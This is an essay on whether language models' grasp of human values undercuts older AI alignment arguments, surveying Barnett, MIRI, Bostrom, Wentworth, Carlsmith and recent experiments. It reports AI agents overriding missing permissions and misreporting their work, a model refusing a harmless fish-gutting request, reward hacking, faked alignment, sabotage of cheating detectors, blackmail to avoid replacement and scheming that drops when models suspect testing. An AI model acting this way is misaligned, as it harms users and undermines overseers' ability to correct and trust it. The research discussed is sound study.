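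Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop before finishing a task. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its limits. A model rewarded in training for getting past obstacles may treat a missing permission as another obstacle, even if it could explain why the permission matters.

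That is a plausible explanation of how a model could come to know a rule and override it, but the published reports don't establish that this happened. The inaccurate accounts are ambiguous too, because a model that has lost track of a long task will misreport what it did without intending to mislead. Its mistakes should then make its work look worse about as often as better, whereas a model that has learned to please its users should err mostly in its own favour. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI will investigate the root cause and keep the same underlying model for future versions, using further training to reward the right behaviour.

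## Did language models refute the older arguments?

Readers of Yudkowsky's story about the Outcome Pump often took it as a prediction that AI would lack common sense. After OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, some said the prediction had failed, since the model plainly knew that nobody wants their mother blown out of a burning building. Researchers at MIRI answered that they had always expected AI to understand such things, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, objected that this answer leaves out another problem they had called hard.

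The dispute involves three claims. The first is that a superintelligence would understand human values. The second is that people could obtain a usable, inspectable account of those values before anyone built a superintelligence. Barnett calls the problem of producing this account *value identification*. The third is that people could get an AI to care about human values.

Barnett agrees that MIRI's researchers expected a superintelligence to understand us. But he argues that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger thought both value identification and getting an AI to care would be hard. He thinks GPT-4 makes value identification look easier, so they should have become somewhat more hopeful.

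### A function that people can consult

An AI can understand human values without giving anybody a usable account of them. It might lie or say nothing when people ask which outcomes are good. A solution to value identification would be a function that takes a description of any outcome and returns how good that outcome is.

Suppose the care home's developers write a planning program that has no information about what residents want. The program uses a language model to judge how good each rota it considers would be for the residents, and keeps the one judged best. The language model doesn't have to care about the residents, because the planner uses its judgments as a goal. The staff can read the judgments and object to any that look wrong.

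Barnett thinks GPT-4 was on the way to providing such a function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and he expected later models, which would also handle images, to judge outcomes about as reliably as an ordinary person. He accepts that this would not make a powerful AI care about maximising the function.

People can inspect this kind of function only through its answers, because nobody can yet determine a model's values from the numbers in its network. If the model misjudges an unusual outcome, people will find out only if they ask about that outcome and notice the mistake.

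### What MIRI's researchers had written

Most of Barnett's evidence dates from 2016 and 2017. Arbital, a reference website that Yudkowsky contributed to, listed the complexity of value as a central difficulty in value identification. Another Arbital page described an ideal function that would take a complete physical description of the universe and return its true value. According to the page, such a function would probably solve "the whole problem" for a superintelligence.

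In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable to explain why we should expect alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles, which at first it can do only by making people happy. After an upgrade, it proposes injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs. After another upgrade, it thinks of making people's brains release their own opiates. It also realises that the programmers would change its goal if they knew, so it keeps behaving in ways that reassure them. Barnett takes the fable to mean that badly specified goals are one of the main reasons alignment is hard.

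In a 2017 talk, Soares used a scene from the Disney film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that the objective Mickey gave the broom left out other things Mickey cares about. He also distinguished learning the right objective from connecting it to the part of the AI that maximises it, and considered both critical.

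MIRI's 2017 technical agenda partly supports each side. It gives the example of a system that tries to cure cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. MIRI's researchers wrote that it was "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks, which supports Barnett. But they also wrote that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals would not be sufficient, because people would still have to build it to pursue them. They suggested that systems could learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats. Language models are much closer to that suggestion than to a hand-written rule.

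### The replies

In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had always thought it straightforward in theory to give a system accurate beliefs, but hard to shape its preferences. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because all the detail has to get into the AI's preferences. He compared an AI's ability to predict human values to low-friction ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but aren't the main problem. Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

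Yudkowsky continues this argument in a May 2024 note at the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, where he complains that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He points out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that an essay about what AIs couldn't do would have used an AI as its example. The note is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pump fails through stupidity, because the pump has no mind. But it doesn't answer Barnett, who reads the essay as being about how hard it is to get all of a person's judgements into a wish.

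Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations. He noted that the AI in the fable about smiles talks to its programmers in English and predicts how they will react, so a lack of understanding can't be its problem. He said the broom shows how hard it is to define even a small task so that maximising the definition does no serious harm. He also found the term "value identification" unclear, because Arbital's page on it was only three sentences long and could have been about an agent's beliefs or its goals.

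A 2016 paper by Soares looks like better evidence for Barnett. In it, Soares warned that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger explained this remark with another example from the paper. Programmers want an AI to make diamonds, so they find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and define its goal in terms of them. The AI then learns better physics. Its new model contains protons, neutrons and electrons but nothing labelled as an atom, so its goal may no longer refer to anything. On this reading, Soares was worried about finding the right part of an AI's model, connecting it to the goal, and keeping it connected as the model changed.

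Bensinger's explanation is convincing, but it also supports Barnett's argument, because developers who can ask a model in English whether a resident is content don't have to find the concept of contentment among the network's numbers. A commenter summarized Barnett's argument in these terms, and Barnett accepted the summary. Even if a full account of human values would fill a thousand books, an instruction to ask GPT-4 what is good takes only one line.

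Bensinger asked what this gains, since an AI could already consult a human. Another critic pointed out that an instruction to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would solve part of the alignment problem. Others objected that a person on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the background to its decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and follow its reasoning as it planned. That is an advantage, but it doesn't ensure that the rest of the AI acts on the model's advice.

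Soares was unmoved partly because, by his own recollection, he had predicted in late 2021 or early 2022 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. A reader replied that GPT-3 had appeared in 2020, so Soares might already have changed his mind before making that prediction. Soares also thought that choosing something worth optimising for was less than a fifth of the problem, and that most of the rest was getting a powerful AI to aim at any chosen target. If so, even a complete solution to value identification would leave most of the problem unsolved.

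### Ordinary judgement and ideal reflection

One commenter concluded that the two sides meant different things by "human values". In the commenter's view, Barnett meant what you learn by asking people what they value and what they would do in various situations, while MIRI's researchers often meant what people would want after ideal reflection, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*.

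Suppose someone in 1700 had built a perfect model of the ordinary moral judgements of the people around them. In many places, it would have classed slavery as acceptable. We hope those people would have condemned slavery on ideal reflection, but nobody could have worked that out by averaging their answers. The commenter thought that finding out what people would want on reflection was about as hard as making original scientific discoveries, and far beyond GPT-4.

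Yudkowsky did sometimes set this higher standard. In 2008 he wrote that no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would need moral arguments to settle them.

Barnett answers that MIRI's researchers also discussed less ambitious systems. Arbital described an AI that would carry out a limited task, such as curing cancer without killing patients. Its designers would need to tell it what a safe cure looked like, but not give it a complete theory of value. Yudkowsky has also said that when he calls alignment difficult, he means we can't even expect to get an AI that won't kill everybody. Barnett's answer is well supported. We can tell that Mickey wanted a dry floor without ideal reflection, so if the broom illustrates value misspecification, ordinary judgement is a fair standard for that example.

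### Consulting a function and optimising it

A function that is accurate enough to consult can still be unsafe to optimise. Suppose the language model that judges the care home's rotas approves one in a thousand terrible ones. A manager who asks it about a few dozen rotas will probably not see such a mistake. A program that searches through a billion terrible rotas for the one with the highest rating will find about a million that the model approves. If the model rates any of these above every good rota, the program will choose a terrible one.

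Barnett's essay uses two standards for value identification. He defines it as specifying a function that people can safely optimise, but he accepts a solution that judges about as well as a human. The two standards would be equivalent only if human judgement were itself safe to optimise, and Bensinger says that even goals far more complex than producing smiles tend to fail when optimised hard.

Barnett can reply that the broom was an easy case. A language model would have told Mickey's broom to stop long before the water reached the stairs, and a planner that consulted the model about a modest number of sensible plans would avoid most of the disasters in the older stories. The remaining disagreement is about how extensively future systems will search for plans, and GPT-4's answers to ethical questions can't settle it.

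### Doing what people intend

A year later, Barnett stood by his essay but thought he had worded it carelessly. Around 2015, he said, people who wrote about AI safety commonly expected developers to give an AI a specific goal, as computer code or perhaps as an English instruction, and expected the AI to pursue that goal exactly, including any flaws in it. Language models instead usually do what the user meant. Barnett restated his main point in terms of this behaviour because everybody had expected a superintelligence to understand English.

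In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett accepts that GPT-4 might predict human morality without caring about it, or might be lying about its motives. He finds it more plausible that its good behaviour generalises naturally, as you might expect a person's to.

One critic told Barnett that people worried about AI had always expected systems too weak to seize power to behave well. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines driverless vehicles and military robots becoming safer as they become smarter, until people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A more general AI then passes all its tests and turns on people once it is strong enough. It may have been pretending all along, but Bostrom also describes an AI that sincerely wants to make its sponsor happy and behaves well until it is smart enough to think of doing so by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

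Barnett replied that language models don't appear to be behaving well as part of a plan to gain power. They can explain what would happen if they were shut down, but this knowledge doesn't make them try to prevent it. The critic agreed that GPT-4 wasn't plotting, but thought its values might still be slightly wrong in a way that would matter only in a far more intelligent system. He also said GPT-4 was barely an agent, so it wasn't the sort of AI he and Bostrom had warned about. The two agreed it was good news for AI to acquire knowledge of the world before learning to pursue long-term goals.

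Barnett then predicted that within a few years models would act much more independently but remain about as willing to accept correction. The critic doubted that his own prediction would differ from Barnett's until it was too late to matter. This is awkward for Bostrom's argument. If it implies that weak systems will behave well, their good behaviour can neither refute nor confirm it, so its supporters need other evidence about what stronger systems will do.

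By 2026 AI agents were doing long tasks on their own, and the evidence about their conduct was mixed. Serious misconduct was rare when OpenAI simulated its staff's coding tasks, but other agents attacked Hugging Face after noting that nobody had authorised it. These cases of misconduct count against Barnett's broader description of models as doing what people intend, though they don't directly test his prediction about accepting correction. Mickey's broom faithfully carried out a badly worded instruction, but these agents departed from one they understood.

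### The argument over Bostrom

A very similar dispute arose in 2025. John David Pressman, in an essay on different kinds of AI catastrophe, listed beliefs that he thought events had disproved. He wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. He quoted the passage about the AI that makes us happy to show what Bostrom had believed, but in that passage Bostrom grants that the AI may know we meant something else. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place, objected that the quotation contradicted Pressman's claim about it, and Claude and Gemini agreed with Habryka.

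Pressman was thinking of an earlier moment in the AI's development. In Bostrom's book, programmers must write the goal in code. Programming languages have no word for happiness, so they would have to define it using mathematical operations and the contents of a computer's memory. Bostrom expects their definition to be bad. If they already had an AI that understood happiness and that they could still correct, they would use its concept instead, so Pressman infers that Bostrom didn't expect such an AI to be available in time.

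Pressman spelled this out in 13 steps and admitted that the inference was less obvious than he had thought. He suggested rewording his claim to say that good representations of concepts such as happiness can exist at the start of the training that gives an AI its goals. Habryka eventually replied that he could at least see roughly how an argument might go.

Another reader objected that Bostrom might have expected an early AI to understand happiness but thought that nobody would know how to connect its understanding to a goal. After all, Bostrom had written about "value loading", the problem of getting values into an AI's goals. Pressman considered this reading possible but thought it fitted the rest of the book badly. He also expected bad results from naively training an AI on a learned concept of happiness. But he thought that a problem nobody had known how to solve even in principle had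 become "merely tricky".

### Why timing matters

A finished superintelligence could understand what we mean even if the system that programmers are still building does not. Many of the older stories assumed a different order of events from the one language models have followed so far.

| Stage | Many older stories | Language models so far |
|---|---|---|
| First | Programmers give a goal to an early AI that can't understand ordinary language | Pretraining teaches the model a great deal about what people want |
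| Next | The AI improves itself and comes to understand people | Post-training shapes what the model does with this knowledge |
| Afterwards | The AI understands its makers' mistake but is too powerful for them to correct | People can still test the model and train it again |

In 2010 someone remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied, "Well said." If he meant it, he expected AI to master language only shortly before it became too powerful to control. Bensinger has conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be as good with language as GPT-3 and GPT-4 before it could match people at science in general. Barnett suspects that this is partly why they thought specifying goals would be so hard. A reader who defended him remembered the old reasoning similarly, as saying that a superintelligence could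 extract human values for us but would kill us first.

So MIRI's researchers did always expect AI to understand people eventually, but as their critics say, it happened earlier than the older stories assumed. One pessimist in the discussion still thought the news was bad overall. He considered the success of neural networks a large setback, because nobody can see how they reach their answers, and the central role of language models only a small improvement. Developers might get an AI to think in sentences that people can read, but he didn't want a model's predictions of how humans talk about morality to govern a superintelligence.

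### The strongest case on each side

In October 2023, about two weeks after Barnett's essay, Zack Davis presented the disagreement as a dialogue between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist.

Simplicia's main evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4, playing a helpful assistant, agrees to let her shut it down. She points out that you could connect its answer to a command that really switched it off. When she has the model play an obsessive pizza chef and proposes turning off the oven for a week, it objects. She takes this as evidence that the model doesn't agree to be shut down just because it can't see how that would interfere with a goal. She also mentions a robot that uses a language model to turn a remark about a spill into a plan to fetch a sponge. She sees these systems as reflections of human common sense, unlike a program that searches every possible action for the one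 that best serves some arbitrary goal.

Doomimir answers with an analogy about an alien whom people have captured and forced to act in a play. She learns her lines in English and delivers them perfectly. Her character's obedience shouldn't reassure a director who worries that she will rebel after the show. Similarly, a model's ability to write an obedient character's lines doesn't show what the model would do if it were far more intelligent. He adds that if a search would find ways to kill you when given unlimited computing power, you shouldn't run it with less and hope that it doesn't find them.

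Simplicia notices a weakness in the comparison. The alien had goals before anyone captured her, whereas a network starts with random numbers and gets any goals it has from training. Training could in principle produce strange results, but networks often generalise sensibly. For example, a network trained on 80 per cent of the problems in a small system of arithmetic can get the rest right. She accepts that obedience may break down somewhere between GPT-4 and a superintelligence, but she wants to know when and under what conditions.

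Her question is a good one, and Doomimir has no precise answer. But the arithmetic example favours her side more than an example of training on human approval would, because every answer in its training data was correct, whereas human raters reward some false ones. The actress example shows that good behaviour is compatible with bad motives, and the arithmetic example shows that training can teach exactly what its designers intended. Neither example shows which outcome is more likely when an AI is trained on human values.

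### What the evidence changed

MIRI's researchers and Bostrom claimed that a superintelligence would understand human values, and language models have not refuted that claim. The models do refute the view that machines could not learn common sense about people from text. Some other sceptics held that view, and careless readers attributed it to MIRI's researchers and Bostrom as well. Language models also count against the expectation that this understanding would arrive too late to use.

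Barnett is mostly right about value identification. MIRI's researchers did describe it as hard, even if they considered it a small part of the problem and used the term loosely. In the studies of everyday manners and moral dilemmas, models gave answers close enough to people's own to be worth consulting, which is a large change from 2017. But the same models can reverse their advice when somebody rewords a question, and nobody has shown that their judgements match what people would want on ideal reflection or would remain safe under a very powerful search. Barnett's evidence therefore supports the claim that models provide a function people can consult about familiar situations, but his own definition requires more than that.

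The evidence about whether AIs care about human values has changed least. Current models usually do what people mean rather than following instructions to absurd extremes, so someone who in 2015 expected those extremes from any general AI should have become more optimistic. Vojta Kovarik, who sides with MIRI on the history, grants that current models care about our preferences in some sense, but says the problem was always to make powerful AIs care robustly, including in new situations and under much stronger optimisation. He would change his mind if, for example, developers could make models that users couldn't talk out of their rules, without relying on separate filters to catch bad requests and answers. Agents that override rules they have just acknowledged don't meet that standard, and they are still far weaker than the systems the older arguments were about.

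## Does understanding human values make it easier to get an AI to care about them?

Barnett found it plausible that language models' good behaviour generalises naturally. One possible reason is that pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty, harm and consent before anyone rewards it for pursuing a goal, so post-training may only have to connect its behaviour to concepts it already has. On this argument, understanding human values makes it much easier to get a model to care about them, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

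### Concepts first, goals second

Suppose the care home's developers reward a model for its answers to 500 messages from staff, and every rewarded answer takes account of what the residents would want. A network that started from random numbers would have no concept of what a resident wants, so it would probably pick up a crude pattern that fitted the 500 answers, such as using the word "dignity". A pretrained network already has the concept, because it needed one to predict complaints and love letters. Training adjusts a network in small steps that should raise the reward, and using an existing concept probably takes less change than building a new one. The good behaviour should then extend to messages unlike the original 500, because the concept applies to those too.

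John Wentworth, an alignment theorist, set out a detailed version of this argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins by noting that a perfect simulation of every molecule in a person's body would predict everything that person did, including what they did because of their values. But nothing in the simulation would be labelled "values", so you'd still have to work out which patterns of molecules corresponded to them.

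The same is true of trees in a molecular simulation of a forest. Yet when researchers look inside networks trained only to predict, they often find that one neuron, or a simple combination of a few, responds to trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a *natural abstraction*, a concept that summarises everything about an object that affects things far away. The exact position of each molecule in an oak doesn't affect what you see from across a field, because the movement of the air obscures such details. A network can't keep track of every molecule, so it has to rely on such summaries, and different networks should arrive at similar ones.

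Wentworth thinks "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that people have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns. He estimated a 70 per cent chance that many kinds of systems trained to predict, including neural networks, would develop a simple internal representation of human values. He later became more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but remained less sure that "human values" is one itself.

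The next step is to train the system on feedback, which is always a proxy for what people want. Wentworth hopes that the system will use its concept of human values as a shortcut for predicting the feedback. Suppose this concept correctly predicts 90 of every 100 ratings, while a detailed model of the raters, including their mistakes, would predict 92. Over 100 ratings, the detailed model predicts only two more correctly, which may not be enough for training to build it, but over a million ratings it predicts 20,000 more. The feedback therefore has to be good enough to lead the system to human values but too noisy or scarce to teach it the raters' mistakes, and Wentworth says such feedback may not exist.

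He put the chance that this step works at 10 to 20 per cent, assuming the system has the simple representation, and the chance that the whole route works at about 10 per cent. He halved the latter estimate for the long run, because the AI would have to help align its successors and nobody could reliably check that it was aligned itself. He thought the most likely failure was that developers would keep whichever systems looked well behaved, and so select for looking good. He still thought the route compared well with some more elaborate proposals because, if it worked, the AI would pursue a basically correct model of human values rather than a constructed approximation.

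The evidence since 2020 mostly supports the first half of Wentworth's argument. Language models predict people's judgements well, and a simple rule can recover moral categories from their internal activity. Researchers have also translated between the internal representations of different text models without matched pairs of examples, which would be hard if each model represented the world in its own way. Pressman, who took part in the dispute over Bostrom, cites this work as a reason to doubt that AI minds will be utterly alien. But he notes that networks that represent the world in the same way can still have different goals.

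### Morality before power

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are far more optimistic in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They argue that values can't be very complex, since almost everyone in a society shares them and children learn them within a few years. An AI should therefore learn them before it becomes dangerous, so it would want to help people keep it moral as it grew more powerful. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 per cent. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, disputes that figure in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023).

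The comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because children are born with drives much like their parents' and don't have to learn to want company or dislike pain. A child born wanting only to sort pebbles might learn our moral vocabulary just as quickly without changing what it wanted. A critic of the essay guessed that a full description of human values might fit in less than a gigabyte, which an AI can easily learn but nobody can write out as a goal.

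Soares, who admitted he had only skimmed the essay, responded to it in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*. He thought the section on values made the common mistake of confusing an AI's ability to work out what people want with caring about it. Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which was that training can easily connect human values to an AI's decisions, so as AIs become more capable, an aligned one will appear before one that could destroy civilisation. Another reader objected that the essay's examples showed AIs making moral judgements but didn't show that those judgements motivated them.

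Pope's version is the one worth arguing about because experiments can check it. It makes a claim about what training can easily produce, rather than concluding that an AI will care about human values because it knows them.

### Which concept does training pick?

A pretrained model has many concepts besides the concept of what people want, and several of them may predict reward equally well. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the researcher Sam Marks gives the example of a model that knows its overseers reward it by pressing a thumbs-up button. Throughout training, they press the button exactly when they are happy with an answer, so the model could come to value either people's happiness or the pressing of the button. Marks doesn't think it is obvious which, because both ideas are simple for a model that knows a lot about the world.

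Today's pretraining text includes many descriptions of how companies train chatbots, so a model may start with a fairly good idea of what raters approve of. This undermines the shortcut Wentworth hoped for, which assumes that a model already has a usable concept of human values but would need a lot of data to learn accurately how the feedback process works.

If the two concepts always agree in training, the result depends on which one is easier for the network to use. If they disagree because raters make mistakes, reward favours the model that follows the raters, as with the chatbot that learned to tell people what they already believed. Marks points out that the ease of learning human values then doesn't help much, unless developers stop training before the model learns the difference. He would want a good argument that its values were already robust by that point.

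He also warns that the problem may appear suddenly as models improve. Training can't reward a model for tricking its overseers until the model can trick them, and a model can't come to value a button it doesn't know about. Pope would presumably answer that by then the model will already care about people. That requires the model to care about people before it learns to trick them, and there is some evidence against that order, since feedback has already made some models better at persuading evaluators without making them more accurate.

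### Borrowed thoughts and underlying motives

Soares doubts that training an AI to reason like a good person would ensure that it has a good person's motives. He imagines developers using a vast record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts to train an AI to think as he would have. The AI applies this way of thinking to its own situation. It notices that it isn't human and that strangers are trying to use it for their own purposes, so it decides to work out what it really wants before helping them. That might be a sensible conclusion for someone thinking like von Neumann, but it could lead the AI to act in ways he never would have.

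The example assumes that the AI has motives that the training didn't copy. If it had learned von Neumann's concerns along with his style of reasoning, it would find those concerns when it looked inside itself. Optimists expect this, because a record of someone's thoughts is full of what that person wants. Soares expects the AI to have other motives underneath the copied thoughts. Listening to the AI talk can't settle the matter, because it would talk in much the same way in either case.

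Soares also gives little weight to current models' good behaviour. He compares it to training squirrels to reproduce and being reassured that they haven't invented birth control. Nobody expected squirrels to invent it, so the fact that they haven't is almost no evidence about what much cleverer squirrels would do. Carlsmith complains in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that people who worry about alignment often count a model's bad behaviour in new situations as evidence but ignore its good behaviour. He has a point, because if the behaviour of weak systems isn't evidence about strong ones, critics can't use weak systems' failures as evidence either, though they can still use them to illustrate what they mean.

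### What later training might undo

After pretraining, developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on hard tasks whose answers software can check, such as programming and mathematics. This might weaken dispositions the model acquired earlier. One critic of Belrose and Pope argues that as training builds more general problem-solving machinery, the old goals needn't carry over to it. A capable planner can score well on a coding task with almost any final goal, so the reward doesn't favor kind goals over others. GPT-6.1 Astra, which became more persistent but less careful about permission, may be an example.

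Pressman describes a different way earlier kindness could fail. He pictures a future system as a language model combined with a planner. The language model suggests next steps, as a decent person might, and the planner searches through long sequences of them for the one that best matches a goal. The search programs used for chess and Go have no notion of kindness, so any kindness has to come from the language model or the goal. With a shallow search, the system mostly does what the language model would have done anyway, but a deep search can combine individually unremarkable steps into a plan the language model would almost never have proposed.

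The goal is a learned representation, and it includes accidental features of the examples it was learned from. If the care home's AI learned what contented residents are like from photographs taken at parties, its idea of contentment may include paper hats and open mouths. A planner that searches widely enough may find an activity programme that produces hats and open mouths without enjoyment. Pressman calls this overfitting to the goal representation. He doubts that the first very capable AIs will fail this way, but he doesn't think a good representation of human values rules it out.

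Byrnes adds that almost all of Belrose and Pope's essay would fail if developers trained future AI very differently from current language models. Belrose disagrees, saying that their arguments hold whenever developers train a system by directly adjusting its network. That may be true of their claims about control, but the argument from early concepts also depends on the AI learning what people want before it starts pursuing rewards. An AI that learned mostly by trial and error from the start would do these in the opposite order, much like the agent that ran past the coin.

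### Do safe motives have to be humanlike?

Carlsmith thinks early concepts make humanlike motives more likely, but he also thinks it plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange ones. He disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what follows from this. (He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, and said that he was speaking only for himself.)

For the sake of argument, he accepts that if an AI optimised the world extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be nearly worthless. On that assumption, current methods can't produce a "sovereign" AI, one so trustworthy that nobody would need to be able to stop it. He thinks developers should instead aim for an AI that follows instructions safely. Such an AI mainly has to reject chances to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown or seize power. A person can refuse to steal without having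 the right theory of what the world's wealth is for. Similarly, an AI might have odd long-term preferences, or none, and still refuse to deceive its users.

Carlsmith uses four factors to explain when an AI would go rogue: how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the rogue acts themselves, how much it dislikes the consequences of failing, and how much it wants the power it could gain. Suppose an AI values the legitimate option at 60, a world it controls at 100 and a failed attempt at 0. With an 80 per cent chance of success, an attempt is worth 80 on average, so it tries. If its aversion to the rogue acts takes 30 off the value of either outcome, an attempt is worth 50 and it declines.

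If success were certain, however, the attempt would be worth 70 and the AI would go ahead. Fear of failure restrains an AI less as it becomes more powerful, so its aversion to the acts matters more. In this example, the aversion has to exceed 40 to stop the AI in every case. An absolute refusal to commit rogue acts would also work, provided the AI recognised every rogue act as one.

Carlsmith argues that the aversion needn't be humanlike. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would, such as misreading a picture altered with carefully chosen noise, but can still be reliable enough for ordinary use. Similarly, an AI's refusals could rest on unfamiliar concepts, as long as it still refused in the dangerous situations it actually met. He adds that most of the misbehaviour seen so far has had fairly understandable causes, such as finishing a task, playing a persona or protecting a value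 like harmlessness, rather than an alien long-term goal.

Carlsmith concedes several points to his opponents. An AI that wants a forbidden result may look for the closest method that its scruples allow, much as some agents in the UK AISI tests justified an action because nobody had explicitly forbidden it. It might also only pretend to have scruples. Strange motives are also harder to predict, which matters if the AI's first real chance to take control comes in a situation that nobody could test. Carlsmith is alarmed by the idea of relying on alien minds smarter than us to refuse, and would want to do so only briefly, if at all. His argument therefore lowers the standard that developers have to meet, but doesn't show that they can meet it.

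### Bad behaviour that spreads

Surprising evidence on whether an AI's values are connected comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with code that contained security holes, without warning the user. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, gave dangerous advice or praised Nazis. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

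The result depended on the assistant's apparent intent. When the researchers changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code but didn't turn nasty elsewhere. This suggests that the original training did more than teach a bad coding habit. It seems to have strengthened a general picture of an assistant that would secretly harm its user, which then affected the model's behavior outside coding.

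Other groups found the same pattern. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were then misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a very small model. OpenAI's work on persona features linked the effect to an internal feature that is most active on text about morally dubious characters, and showed that further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's behaviour.

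Optimists find this encouraging because it suggests that a model represents the different parts of good conduct as connected. If training on bad code can make a model behave worse in general, training it to behave well in cases developers can check may make it behave better in cases they can't. The argument from early concepts predicts this kind of generalization. Pretraining had already taught the model what kind of person sabotages a customer's program, so a few thousand examples were enough for it to take on that person's other traits.

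On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the result a positive but minor update. They accept that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but they doubt that the "goodness" a model has learned is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue. It might give too much weight to what is socially acceptable and too little to uncomfortable truths. They mention an older Llama model that refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. They also think that having a concept of goodness doesn't mean the concept drives the whole system, particularly as the system becomes smarter.

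The fish case shows that an older model's idea of goodness was clumsy, and newer models refuse fewer harmless requests. Their other objection is more serious, and the experiment gives it some support. If 6,000 examples can push a carefully trained model towards cruelty and a few hundred can bring it back, its good conduct is easy to produce but also easy to undo. The experiment also doesn't show which character, if any, a model would settle into if nobody trained it towards one.

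A later study is harder to reconcile with the optimistic view. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks where those methods worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and cooperate with malicious users. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted as an agent. In this study, the effects of safety training spread less widely than the effects of learning to cheat.

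But the same study found a simple remedy, and the early-concepts argument would explain why it worked. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated almost constantly, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The reward for cheating was the same, so the difference must have come from how the model interpreted cheating. As with the security class, training changed the model's general conduct more when the behaviour implied a bad character.

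### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

If meaning matters this much, developers might get better results by teaching a model why some behaviour is good than by only rewarding it. Several projects in 2025 and 2026 tried this and tested the models in situations unlike those in training.

Bronson Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, taught two OpenAI models a short set of principles against secretly withholding or distorting information, and trained them to reason about these before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that, across 26 evaluations that differed from the training tasks, covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. However, the models often reasoned that they were being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert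 actions. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model does not think it is being tested.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), by Chloe Li and colleagues, comes closest to a direct test of the early-concepts argument. The researchers trained models on documents about their intended values before teaching them how to behave. In one experiment, the documents for one model attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a fondness for America, while those for another attributed the same preferences to a concern for affordability. Both models then received identical training on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first expressed pro-American views on unrelated subjects, and the second expressed views that favoured affordability. What a model learns before its behavioural training can therefore change how it generalises from that training.

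The researchers used the same method on agents that might blackmail people or otherwise misbehave to avoid being replaced. In Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, it reduced such behaviour from 54 to 7 per cent of cases, while the kind of training Schoen's team used reduced it to 14 per cent. Documents that explained the values behind the rules also worked better than those that only stated the rules.

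Anthropic reported similar findings in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Training a model on examples of an AI resisting temptation in scenarios much like those in the test lowered misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When Anthropic rewrote the answers so that the AI also reasoned about its values, misconduct fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI advised users facing moral dilemmas, worked about as well, even though these situations were unlike those in the test. In another experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants its models to follow, along with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

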